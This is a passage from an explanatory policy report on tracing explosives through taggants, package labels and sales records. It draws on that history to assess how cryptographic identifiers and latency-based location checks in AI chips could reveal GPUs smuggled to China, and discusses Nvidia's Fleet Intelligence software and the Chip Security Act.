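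Manufacturers also worried about lawsuits, since taggants would help victims' lawyers, as well as the police, identify who made an explosive. The committee expected more suits against the industry, under theories such as negligence and product liability, but thought that many would fail. It reasoned that an unreadable taggant would not have caused the explosion, and that courts would probably put most of the blame on the bomber. Manufacturers would still have to pay lawyers to defend the suits they won. In Switzerland, according to ATF, explosives makers were liable only when customers used their products for the intended purpose.

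Lawsuits would also arise if a taggant made an explosive less safe. In July 1979 there was an explosion at a factory in East Camden, Arkansas, run by the explosives maker Goex. Goex claimed that taggants in boosters it was reprocessing had caused the blast. The resulting lawsuit was settled, and nobody has established whether taggants were involved or even present. The four manufacturers in the trial programme eventually withdrew, citing this accident and laboratory tests that had raised doubts about safety.

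### Tagging the booster

An ammonium nitrate bomb needs both a detonator and a booster, which is a small charge of cap-sensitive explosive that sets off a less sensitive one. The committee suggested that tagging these parts could be about as useful to investigators as tagging the ammonium nitrate itself. The taggant would go into small, expensive products instead of cheap bulk fertilizer, so it would add only a modest percentage to the price, and farmers would not spread it on their fields.

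But a tagged booster might not leave enough particles to find. A pound of tagged explosive contains about 1,500 coarse particles, while 1,000 pounds of tagged ammonium nitrate would contain 1.5 million. The Swiss laboratory required ten particles, less than 1 percent of 1,500, but they would have to survive the much larger explosion of the main charge and be found in a much larger field of debris. The committee wanted tests with bombs of at least 1,000 pounds because nobody had established when a booster's taggants would survive and be recoverable.

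ATF had a suitable programme, Dipole Might, which studied vehicle bombs of 50 to 5,000 pounds. But a court-approved agreement in the Oklahoma City prosecution barred the agency from testing improvised devices with more than 50 pounds of ammonium nitrate, and the programme's ammonium nitrate work fell about two years behind. In October 1996, ATF staff added taggants to two test explosions in Israel, but the organisers had switched from ammonium nitrate to TNT, partly because of these restrictions. The switch came too late for the staff to mix the taggants in properly, so the results were inconclusive.

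Safety was the other unresolved question. Tests in the 1970s had found that the plastic chip was incompatible with a TNT mixture of the kind used to cast boosters. Critics objected that some tests used far more taggant than any product would contain. The National Research Council explained that this was normal practice in the industry, because a factory error could concentrate the taggant in one place and a high dose can quickly reveal a reaction that would otherwise take years. Slow reactions matter for boosters, which can be stored almost indefinitely. The Swiss record doesn't show that tagged boosters are safe, because Switzerland neither made nor imported cast boosters for commercial use. Boosters were among the best candidates for tagging on cost, but some of them also had the most worrying safety results.

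Investigators would learn less from a booster's code if the booster had been stolen. Experts told the committee that most of the high explosives used in bombings were stolen. Timothy McVeigh was convicted of the Oklahoma City bombing, and evidence at his trial linked him to the theft of high explosives and detonators from a storage site in Kansas. A taggant might have led investigators only to the site's owner, but it could still have helped by connecting the bombing to a burglary with its own witnesses and physical evidence.

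### The recommendations of 1998

The committee advised the government not to require identification taggants in explosives at that time, because the likely benefits did not appear to justify the costs. It recommended a research programme to develop a taggant that was safe, affordable, useful to the police and harmless to the environment and to mined products, so that one would be ready if bombings became a greater threat. It also warned that adopting a taggant too early could discourage work on better ones.

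The committee wanted manufacturers to tag packaged, cap-sensitive explosives if bombers began to use them more in attacks that caused deaths, injuries or major damage, whether as the main charge or the booster. A suitable taggant would first have to pass its tests. The committee left policymakers to decide when the threat had become serious enough.

Waiting for the threat to grow before requiring taggants saves money while the threat is low. But explosives already in storage when a new rule took effect would remain untagged, and a bomber could use them for some time afterwards. The committee accepted that no response could be immediate, so it wanted the research to begin at once.

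### Diluted fertilizer in Ireland

Governments could also make fertilizer harder to turn into a bomb. In 1972 Northern Ireland limited the ammonium nitrate in fertilizer to 79 percent. Manufacturers made up most of the rest with ground limestone or chalk. The mixture, calcium ammonium nitrate, was already on sale in Ireland, and the added dolomite, a type of limestone, suited the acidic soil. But farmers had to handle about 27 percent more material to apply the same amount of nitrogen.

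British officials believed that diluting ammonium nitrate had led to fewer bombings and might have discouraged some amateurs or reduced the damage. However, the IRA learned to use the diluted product, and its bombs caused devastation in Northern Ireland and London. By 1997 the group favoured the diluted product, even though undiluted ammonium nitrate was available in Great Britain. The officials gave no figures for the supposed fall in bombings, and other controls on explosives changed over the same period, so the effect of dilution alone is unknown.

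ATF concluded from British experience and talks with fertilizer manufacturers that there was no way to make ammonium nitrate inert and keep it cost-effective as a fertilizer. A paper published by the International Fertilizer Association (2012) reports that terrorists had found easy ways to defeat dilution and that the US military's office for countering homemade bombs was looking for new approaches.

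### Controls on sales

The fertilizer industry had begun with a voluntary programme. After a symposium on explosives in September 1995, the Fertilizer Institute, an American trade association, worked with ATF on a campaign called "Be Aware for America". They asked dealers to watch for thefts and suspicious buyers and gave them a free telephone number for reports. The programme cost little and added nothing to the soil, but it relied on dealers to notice a problem.

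In 1997, ATF thought that controlling some chemicals might be more practical than trying to make them inert. The National Research Council's *Limiting Criminal Access to Explosives and Precursor Chemicals* (1998) argued that controlling chemicals alone would bring no substantial benefit while criminals could still easily get commercial explosives. It therefore recommended uniform national rules for buying high explosives, along with secure storage.

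Congress later chose to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate Act, part of a spending law of December 2007, required the Department of Homeland Security to register sellers and buyers, check them against the government's terrorist watch list and make sellers keep records. The department proposed detailed rules in August 2011 but had not finalized them by 2019. Registration could stop a suspicious buyer before an attack and give investigators a list of buyers afterward, but they could not tell from the debris which sale had supplied the bomb.

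## How much tracing do package codes and sales records provide without taggants?

Police can often use package codes and sales records to trace an unexploded cartridge to its last legal buyer. These are much less useful after a blast, which usually destroys the package and its code. If a laboratory identifies the product the bomber used, police can still search the sales records, but the list of buyers may be very long.

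### The American date-shift code

The date-shift code on packaged American high explosives is a bar code, and sellers have to keep records. According to the National Research Council, police can use the codes and records to trace many explosives to their last legal owner. Swiss taggants were less reliable for this in the 1990s because Swiss sales records were less detailed.

ATF uses the codes to help police trace stolen or abandoned explosives. In 1995 the codes and associated records helped it with 240 traces. Most of these probably did not involve a blast, since ATF counted only 167 bombings and attempted bombings over the five years to 1995, or about 33 a year, in which the main filler was dynamite, a water gel or a blasting agent. This suggests that a code on the wrapper is most useful before the explosive goes off, although the count of traces does not show how many led to an arrest.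 Codes have also helped in investigations of attempted bombings, where the wrapper is more likely to be intact.

Gunpowder was much harder to trace. In 1998 the National Research Council's gunpowder committee described a company that packed its own and other makers' powder. The company stamped each canister with a packing date and lot number and kept its packing records indefinitely, but it had no record of where the canisters from a given lot ended up. The large distributors knew how much powder they held but did not track it after it left.

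Few shops had to keep sales records that would fill this gap. Federal law did not regulate retail sales of smokeless powder, or of black powder in amounts below 50 pounds. Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan and the District of Columbia required some form of licence, Mississippi and Virginia required sellers to keep some records, and California had the most detailed rules. In most of the country, an investigator who found a can of powder could learn when the company had packed it, but not who had sold it.

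### Records, taggants or both

The committee rated how well investigators could trace a known powder from a bomb under four arrangements.

| Task | Existing system | With records only | With taggants only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the lot or batch | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Identify the distribution chain | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Identify the last legal purchaser | Low | Moderate | Low | High |
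| Trace the powder to possible suspects | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Link a known suspect's powder to the bomb | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |

The committee raised the rating of the existing system to moderate for finding the purchaser or possible suspects in major cases, where police had the resources to visit many shops.

A taggant alone does little to identify the purchaser, because the police need sales records to connect its code to a name. Records alone work better because a laboratory can usually identify the product from unburned grains, and shops can then list the people who bought it. That list may be short and very useful if the powder is rare, but a popular brand could have hundreds of buyers. If the powder also contains a taggant, the police can ignore sales from every other batch.

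Even with both, the committee rated the chance of tracing the powder to a suspect as only moderate, because the last legal purchaser may not be the bomber.

The low rating for identifying a batch with taggants alone seems too pessimistic. A factory that already keeps permanent records of its lots could note the taggant code beside each one, without adding paperwork for shops. In one of the committee's own examples, which does not mention sales records, investigators use a taggant to learn who made a powder and during what period. However, a higher rating for this task would not help police find the buyer.

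### Eight shops and two shops

The committee's invented case of the clerk and the photograph makes taggants look more useful than they would be on their own. In the first version, there are no taggants or registers of buyers, and the manufacturer and its main distributor have sold thousands of pounds of the powder to eight shops within a year. In the second, 100 pounds with one taggant code went to two shops, whose registers list three buyers. Because the second version adds both taggants and registers, the comparison does not show how much the taggant contributed.

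To separate the two, suppose the eight shops sold 3,000 pounds in the year and the average purchase was 3 pounds.

With registers but no taggant, the police would have a list of about 1,000 purchases, too many to investigate one by one. But they already suspect one man and could look for his name. If he had bought the same product two weeks before the bombing, a magistrate might grant the search warrant that the clerk's vague memory could not justify. Police without a suspect could start with the last month's sales, about 80 purchases, but they might miss the bomber because powder keeps for 20 to 50 years and he could have bought it long before.

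With a taggant but no records, the police would know when the powder was made and could rule out any earlier purchase, but they would not know that only two of the eight shops had received that lot. The clerk still could not tell them which powder the man had bought.

With both a taggant and the sales register, the police can narrow the list from about 1,000 purchases to three buyers. The taggant is therefore most valuable when they have no suspect and need a list short enough to investigate. If they already have a name, they can get most of what they need from the register.

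The National Research Council accepted that records alone could help police obtain a warrant. Several forensic investigators told its committee that, even without a tagging programme, they would like shops to give them lists of recent local buyers. The evidence that existing registers had helped was only anecdotal, and nobody had thoroughly studied what they cost. The committee thought companies might even gain from recording their own shipments, because the information would help with sales and marketing. But it expected a central archive to be cumbersome and expensive, and expected companies to worry about the confidentiality of their data.

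### Matching powder without records

A laboratory can match taggants from a bomb scene with those in a suspect's powder using only the two samples, without sales records.

The strength of such a match depends on how many other people own powder with the same code. The committee assumed a lot size of 10,000 pounds, so a code specific to one lot could be in as many as 10,000 one-pound cans. If an industry that made 6 million pounds a year changed its code only annually, the same code could be in 6 million cans. A match would then be very weak evidence, unless the suspect had no ordinary reason to own powder.

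The committee gave two further examples. In one, police lawfully search a suspect's home after a recent bombing and find black powder whose taggants match those from an earlier, unsolved pipe bombing, which could lead to an indictment for the earlier crime. In the other, all the powder in a bomb has burned, but taggants from the scene match those in powder at a suspect's home. A sales register could show that the suspect had bought that type of powder, but it could not connect the powder in his home to the bomb.

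To make such a match, however, the police must already have a suspect and usually a search warrant. Sales records can help earlier, before the police have a suspect.

### The European Union's labels

European governments put most of their effort into labels and records. On 11 March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) reports that the explosives were stolen from a quarry in Tineo, in northern Spain, with a quarryman's help. The attack led to the present labelling system, according to *Identification and traceability of explosives*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

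Before the system existed, national practice varied widely. The European Commission counted nine member states that marked explosives for licensing and record keeping, and three that had databases for tracking them. Spain had some of the strictest controls in Europe, so the Basque separatist group ETA stole or illegally bought explosives in other member states. Identifying where an explosive had come from could take up to two days, according to the Commission's announcement of the new rules, available on the Dutch site Parlement.com as *Betere opsporingsmogelijkheden van explosieven in de EU*.

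The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) requires manufacturers and importers to put a unique identification on each explosive and on its smallest package. The label must include the manufacturer's name and a code made up of two letters for the country, three digits for the factory, and the manufacturer's own product and logistical information. A bar code or matrix code repeats the information for scanners. Each explosive cartridge and each case of cartridges needs its own label. On detonating cord, the code must appear every five metres. Companies may also add electronic tags.

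The American code covers everything a factory makes in one shift, so many customers may have cartridges with the same code. The European code is meant to lead to a single item and the company that last held it.

To make that possible, every company in the chain must record each code it handles, where the explosive is while the company has it, and who receives it next. The records continue until someone uses the explosive. Companies must test their systems regularly and give the authorities a contact who can answer questions outside business hours. They must keep the data for ten years after delivery or, if they know when the explosive's life ended, for ten years after that. National governments must make sure the data survive if a company closes.

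The directive exempts ammunition, explosives made at the blasting site, and explosives delivered unpackaged or by pump truck straight into the borehole. Exported explosives may carry the importing country's marks instead, if those marks allow tracing.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The Identification and Traceability of Explosives (Amendment) Regulations 2012* (2012) explains that industry wanted the original rules changed because a shared computer system for the records was not ready, small items had no room for the full code, and some items, such as fuses, posed very little risk. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2012/4/EU* (2012) amended the rules on 22 February 2012, exempting fuses and certain small primers and allowing makers of other very small items to put the full code on a sealed package instead. Labelling began on 5 April 2013 and full record keeping on 5 April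 2015. By the second date, companies also had to have codes on any old stock they still held, according to the trade magazine Aggregates Business.

The British regulator estimated that delaying its national rules by one year would save businesses about £73,000, which allows rough upper limits on the system's cost to be calculated. The saving included a full year of running costs, so by this estimate running costs in the first year would have been at most £73,000. The rest came from buying equipment a year later. Even if that accounted for the whole saving, the regulator's discount rate of 3.5 percent implies that the equipment would have cost no more than about £2.2 million. Both limits apply only to British businesses and depend on the quality of the regulator's estimate.

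The EU replaced the parent law in 2014. According to EU Monitor, the new version has applied since 20 April 2016 and still requires packages to carry a unique identification.

### Why the Union did not adopt Swiss taggants

In August 2006, when Franco Frattini wanted taggants to top the agenda of a European conference, his spokesman, Friso Roscam Abbing, praised Switzerland's "pretty solid system". According to swissinfo, he said that producers there must tell the police what explosives they make, transport and store. That describes record keeping more than taggants, so part of what attracted the European Commission may have been the record keeping, which it could copy without taggants.

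Fifteen months later, the European Commission's *On enhancing the security of explosives* (2007) called for a unique European marking so that police who found unauthorised explosives could quickly identify the last official owner. It listed additives for tracing explosives only as a subject for research.

The European Commission's impact assessment mentions two objections to taggants but does not say that they decided the matter. Some companies claimed that taggants were very expensive. The assessment also warned that taggant particles left in blasted limestone would end up in concrete. If someone later blew up the concrete with another tagged explosive, it might be impossible to tell which explosive had been used when, and in time traces of taggants might be almost everywhere.

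European manufacturers estimated that close to a million tonnes of explosives were used for civil purposes each year. At the 1997 Swiss price of 0.13 francs per kilogram, tagging a million tonnes would have cost about 130 million francs a year. An exemption for explosives mixed at the blasting site, like the one in Switzerland, would have reduced this cost.

Contamination was also a reasonable concern. A rough calculation gives 1,500 particles per ton of heavily blasted rock. If quarry stone contained anywhere near that many, a ton of rubble could easily contain the ten that the Swiss laboratory required. But the warning about mixed explosives was too strong for the layered plastic chip, because each chip keeps its own code. Chips from old concrete would tend to have older codes, so a concentration of recent codes in the crater would usually come from the bomb.

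The Commission more likely chose labels because it was worried about thefts from factories, stores and quarries, and about explosives crossing borders between countries with different rules. A label that a police officer can scan suits both problems. A taggant's main advantage comes after an explosion, when the label has usually gone.

In 2007 the member states had to mark plastic explosives under the 1991 convention, but did not tag other commercial high explosives. According to the National Research Council, Switzerland was the only country that required taggants in explosives in 1998, and swissinfo still described it as the only one in 2006. Taggants were not necessarily more useful in countries with more bombings. The National Research Council noted that taggants in commercial explosives would have been of little value in Israel, for example, because major bombings there involved improvised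 explosives or material supplied by foreign states.

### What a package code cannot show

Package markings sometimes survive a blast. Investigators cannot rely on finding them, but they can often identify the product in other ways. The National Research Council reported that a forensic chemist who finds dynamite residue can identify the product with fairly simple tests. A manufacturer of ammonium nitrate can also analyse a pellet in detail and tell whether it came from its own plant. These methods may give the police a product to look up in sales records, but they do not reveal the code of a particular cartridge.

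A code on a package also identifies the contents only while the two stay together. The European Commission warned in 2007 that if someone changed the original packaging, investigators would probably be unable to identify what was inside. The directive reduces this problem by requiring a label on each cartridge as well as on the case, and by making distributors who repackage explosives relabel them. But the label is still on the outside, so a thief can remove it much more easily than a taggant.

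The records also depend on the people who keep them. The Commission found that security seemed looser at quarries and building sites than at factories, and the Madrid explosives came from a quarry where a worker helped the thieves. Under the directive, a quarry has to account for each cartridge until someone uses it, which should make a theft easier to notice. But if its entries are false or missing, a label on a recovered cartridge may lead the police only as far as the quarry, and a taggant would have the same limit.

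## Could identifiers built into AI chips reveal diversion?

Identifiers could probably reveal many diverted AI chips, because a server can check an advanced chip's identity and rough location while the chip is running. This would require a register of where each chip belongs, and owners would have to let their chips answer the checks. Even then, the checks would not show who was using a chip over the internet.

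### The smuggling cases

The United States requires a licence for sales of its advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Most of these chips are GPUs, the processors that train and run large AI models, and the leading maker is the American company Nvidia. A chip is diverted if it reaches a buyer or country that the rules do not allow.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* adds that he had "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers. He said the diversion occurred further along the supply chain, "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The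 Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The most detailed allegations come from a case the Justice Department brought in March 2026. Prosecutors say that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. That would be nearly 13,000 GPUs if each accounted for $40,000 of a server's price, a figure assumed here only to give a sense of scale. Prosecutors also allege that the group deceived inspectors. A November 2025 indictment described smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

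Other figures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a research nonprofit, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked a total of $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, but nobody has shown how much of that hardware, if any, went to China. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These figures may overlap, so their sum would not be a reliable total.

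Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs it deployed. He later told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because it could not carry out some of its inspections. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

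### What a chip already carries

Every advanced AI chip has a serial number, which serves the same purpose as the code on a cartridge of explosive but identifies a single chip. Anyone who knows the number can copy it without having the chip, so the number alone is weak proof that a particular chip is present.

Many advanced chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which gives much stronger proof. To check a chip, a server sends it a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to compute a signature from that number. The server tests the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has on file and which does not reveal the secret one. Because the server picks a new number each time, nobody can reuse an old signature. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, includes a check of this kind for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation,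 according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Chips have better labels than explosives do, but they lack a register that links each chip's identity to its current owner. They have no chain of records like the one behind the European Union's explosives labels, and an owner who resells a chip has no general duty to report the new owner or location.

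A register would matter even for chips found in China, because some could be there lawfully. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If such sales resume, an investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai will have to look up whether that particular chip had a licence.

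### Finding a chip and checking one from a distance

An investigator who has a diverted chip or server can use its serial number much like a taggant. After Bloomberg reported Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. That identifies a lawful buyer but not the smuggler, since the buyer could have resold the servers or lost them to theft. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs.

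This kind of tracing starts only when someone finds the hardware, and American inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre to look for it. A location check avoids this problem because a server can run it over a network while the chip is in use, even from hundreds of kilometres away. The check works only if the chip is connected and its owner allows it to respond. Explosives detection has no close equivalent, since a dog or detector has to be near the marked explosive.

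### How delay limits distance

Location verification relies on the limited speed of signals. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the answer.
3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature to confirm which chip has answered.
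4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to go out and come back, so for a round trip of T milliseconds

maximum distance = 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T kilometres

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. In practice the chip will be nearer, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays the signal and the chip needs time to compute its answer. If these added 4 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 600 kilometres away. But the server usually cannot measure how much time they added, so the limit stays at 1,000 kilometres. Repeating the check and using the shortest round trip can reduce the error.

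Added delay can only make a chip look farther away, so an owner who slows the replies cannot make a chip in Shanghai look as if it is in Malaysia. A cautious verifier should make one adjustment, for signals that travel part of the way by radio, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Using that speed for the whole journey raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres.

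The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Place | Distance from Singapore (km) | Shortest possible round trip by fibre (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 | 3 |
| Bangkok | 1,430 | 14 |
| Hong Kong | 2,590 | 26 |
| Shanghai | 3,800 | 38 |

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai or Hong Kong, even on the cautious limit. A chip in Bangkok would fail the same test even if it were where its owner said it was, so it needs a nearer server. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there could rule out China only if the reply took no more than about 1.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that.

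Several servers can narrow the area. If two of them are 1,500 kilometres apart and each receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the circles around them overlap, an area 500 kilometres wide along the line between the servers.

### When a chip does not answer

A good reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, as long as the chip's key is still secret and the server is secure. A missing or slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

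A rule would therefore have to specify how long a chip may go without responding and what happens after that. Suppose checks covered 100,000 GPUs and 1 percent failed in a given month. Someone would have to account for 1,000 GPUs, or 125 machines if each held eight. That seems manageable, particularly if many were at the same few sites, but each site might still need a visit. A failed check, like an alarm from an explosives detector, gives officials a reason to look more closely.

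If the servers in the alleged $510 million diversion had been required to respond from a declared address within 30 days of delivery, those that had gone to China would have failed the check. The manufacturer could then have refused further orders while it investigated, instead of relying on inspectors whom the group allegedly deceived. This is an inference, since no such requirement existed at the time, and a buyer who expected one would have behaved differently.

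### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that does a version of the check. According to Exame, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country it was in. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends readings on temperature, power use, faults and location to an Nvidia cloud service.

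At first, customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it. Nvidia has since begun to use its position as a seller to press customers to install it. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to opt in to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

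That number shows that the software works at scale when owners cooperate, but not how well it would work against an owner who wants to hide something. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how auditors will verify locations. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The requirement applies to neoclouds, but Huang believes that chips leak several sales further down the chain. A company that buys second-hand servers and rents nothing to the public might never have to install the software.

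### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a group that introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill on chip identifiers, on 15 May 2025. The bill has since become less specific about the method. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required exported chips to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Both would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement.

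The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. It lets existing security practices count as a mechanism and allows the Commerce Secretary to waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. It would also require reports of unauthorised chip movements and changes of end user, which would fill part of the gap in the records.

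Rehman noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's definition of a mechanism includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department could therefore implement the law without any check that runs on the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a dishonest owner can prepare for scheduled ones. The objection is sound, and Nvidia's trouble with inspections at Megaspeed is another reason not to rely on visits alone. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, although the department could act before them.

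By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

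The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. Rewards could uncover schemes that a location check would miss, because an employee may know that a company's records are false. The bill still needed approval from the House.

### How chips compare with explosives

Most of the comparison below is an inference from the two sets of facts.

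| Feature | Explosives | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many firms; 25 declared producer states for plastic explosives alone | Very few designers of advanced chips |
| Price | 10 to 15 cents a pound for most American commercial explosives | Tens of thousands of dollars for a typical data-centre chip |
| Survival of the identifier | Has to withstand a blast | Has to last only as long as the working chip |
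| Specificity | As many as 750,000 Swiss cartridges with one code | One identity per chip |
| Stock already sold | Stays unmarked unless someone reprocesses it | Has serial numbers; owners of some models can add monitoring software |
| Substitutes | Homemade explosives | Chips from foreign makers |

The greatest advantage of marking chips rather than explosives is the lower cost relative to the product's price. As an illustration, a location check that added $100 to the cost of a $30,000 chip would add about 0.3% to its price. Even a much more expensive check would be a small share of the price, whereas the finest taggant would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest explosive. The larger expense is likely to be staff to run the servers, maintain the register and visit sites where chips have stopped responding.

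The small number of chipmakers also helps. The fertilizer industry would have had to mark billions of pounds of material from many plants, but a rule on advanced chips could reach most of the market through Nvidia and a few others. The 1991 convention on plastic explosives had a similar advantage. However, Nvidia's chips then pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, so a rule that binds only Nvidia would not directly cover most of the supply chain.

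Chips already sold are less of an obstacle than existing stocks of explosives were, because Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper chips that are already in use. But only willing owners will install it, and chips already smuggled to China will remain without a working check. These older chips should matter less each year as newer ones overtake them.

Identifiers in American chips would not cover foreign chips, just as taggants in commercial explosives do not cover homemade ones. China is building its own chip industry, which includes Huawei, and its products will not carry American identifiers. For now, the smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still want American chips enough to pay intermediaries and take legal risks. If Chinese chips caught up, identifiers would become less useful, as would the export controls they support.

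### The case for a required check

Supporters argue that better checks would allow more trade. According to congressional findings in a draft published by the House Select Committee on China, security mechanisms could bring "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis made a similar argument in a letter to congressional leaders, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state-media summary of an NBC report. The companies develop location technology and admitted they would profit from the bill, so their forecast of higher chip sales deserves some caution.

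Recent events support the argument better than the letter does. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt cut off honest data-centre companies in those countries as well as any smugglers. If the honest companies could have shown where their chips were, the American government and Nvidia might have been able to let their shipments continue. New rules on remote access also contributed to the halt, so a location check would not remove every reason for it, but it would give regulators an alternative to treating a whole country as suspect.

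Supporters also argue more directly that diverted chips strengthen a rival. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that location verification would help in "denying our adversaries access to computing power", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The benefit depends on how many chips the checks would stop, which nobody has measured.

### Old and new objections

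The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Makers and users of gunpowder had objected to taggants on similar grounds. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, so his account is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's later decision to require location software from its customers is better evidence that approximate tracking is feasible. Its reliability against a determined smuggler is still untested, and the association's objection is much stronger on that point.

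Two other objections to taggants have counterparts for AI chips. Data-centre owners may worry that monitoring software will create a security weakness, much as shooters worried that taggants would damage their ammunition. Gun owners also feared a register, and cloud companies may not want their supplier or a foreign government to know how many GPUs they have and where. This second worry is partly justified because the information is commercially valuable, but a neutral body could hold the register and reveal an entry only when a chip failed its check.

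Marking chips raises a fear of hidden control that explosive taggants did not, because a maker can change software remotely but cannot send instructions to a speck of plastic in dynamite. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In response to the proposal for hardware trackers, it said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

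Like Chinese buyers, a government in Europe or the Gulf might hesitate to rely on chips that report to an American company, and might pay more for chips that don't. Explosives makers faced little risk of losing foreign customers in this way. Switzerland exempted exports from its taggant rule, so Swiss companies never had to persuade foreign customers to accept the particles, whereas the Chip Security Act applies specifically to exports.

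Nvidia's answer is to make the software open to inspection, let customers install it themselves and give it no ability to turn a chip off. These choices should reassure honest buyers, but they let dishonest ones remove the software or disconnect it. A check built into the chip would be harder to avoid but also harder for buyers to examine. A possible compromise is a check that measures only distance, sends no other data and has a design that outside experts can inspect. Buyers would still have to trust that the chip they received matched the design.

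### Chinese users of chips outside China

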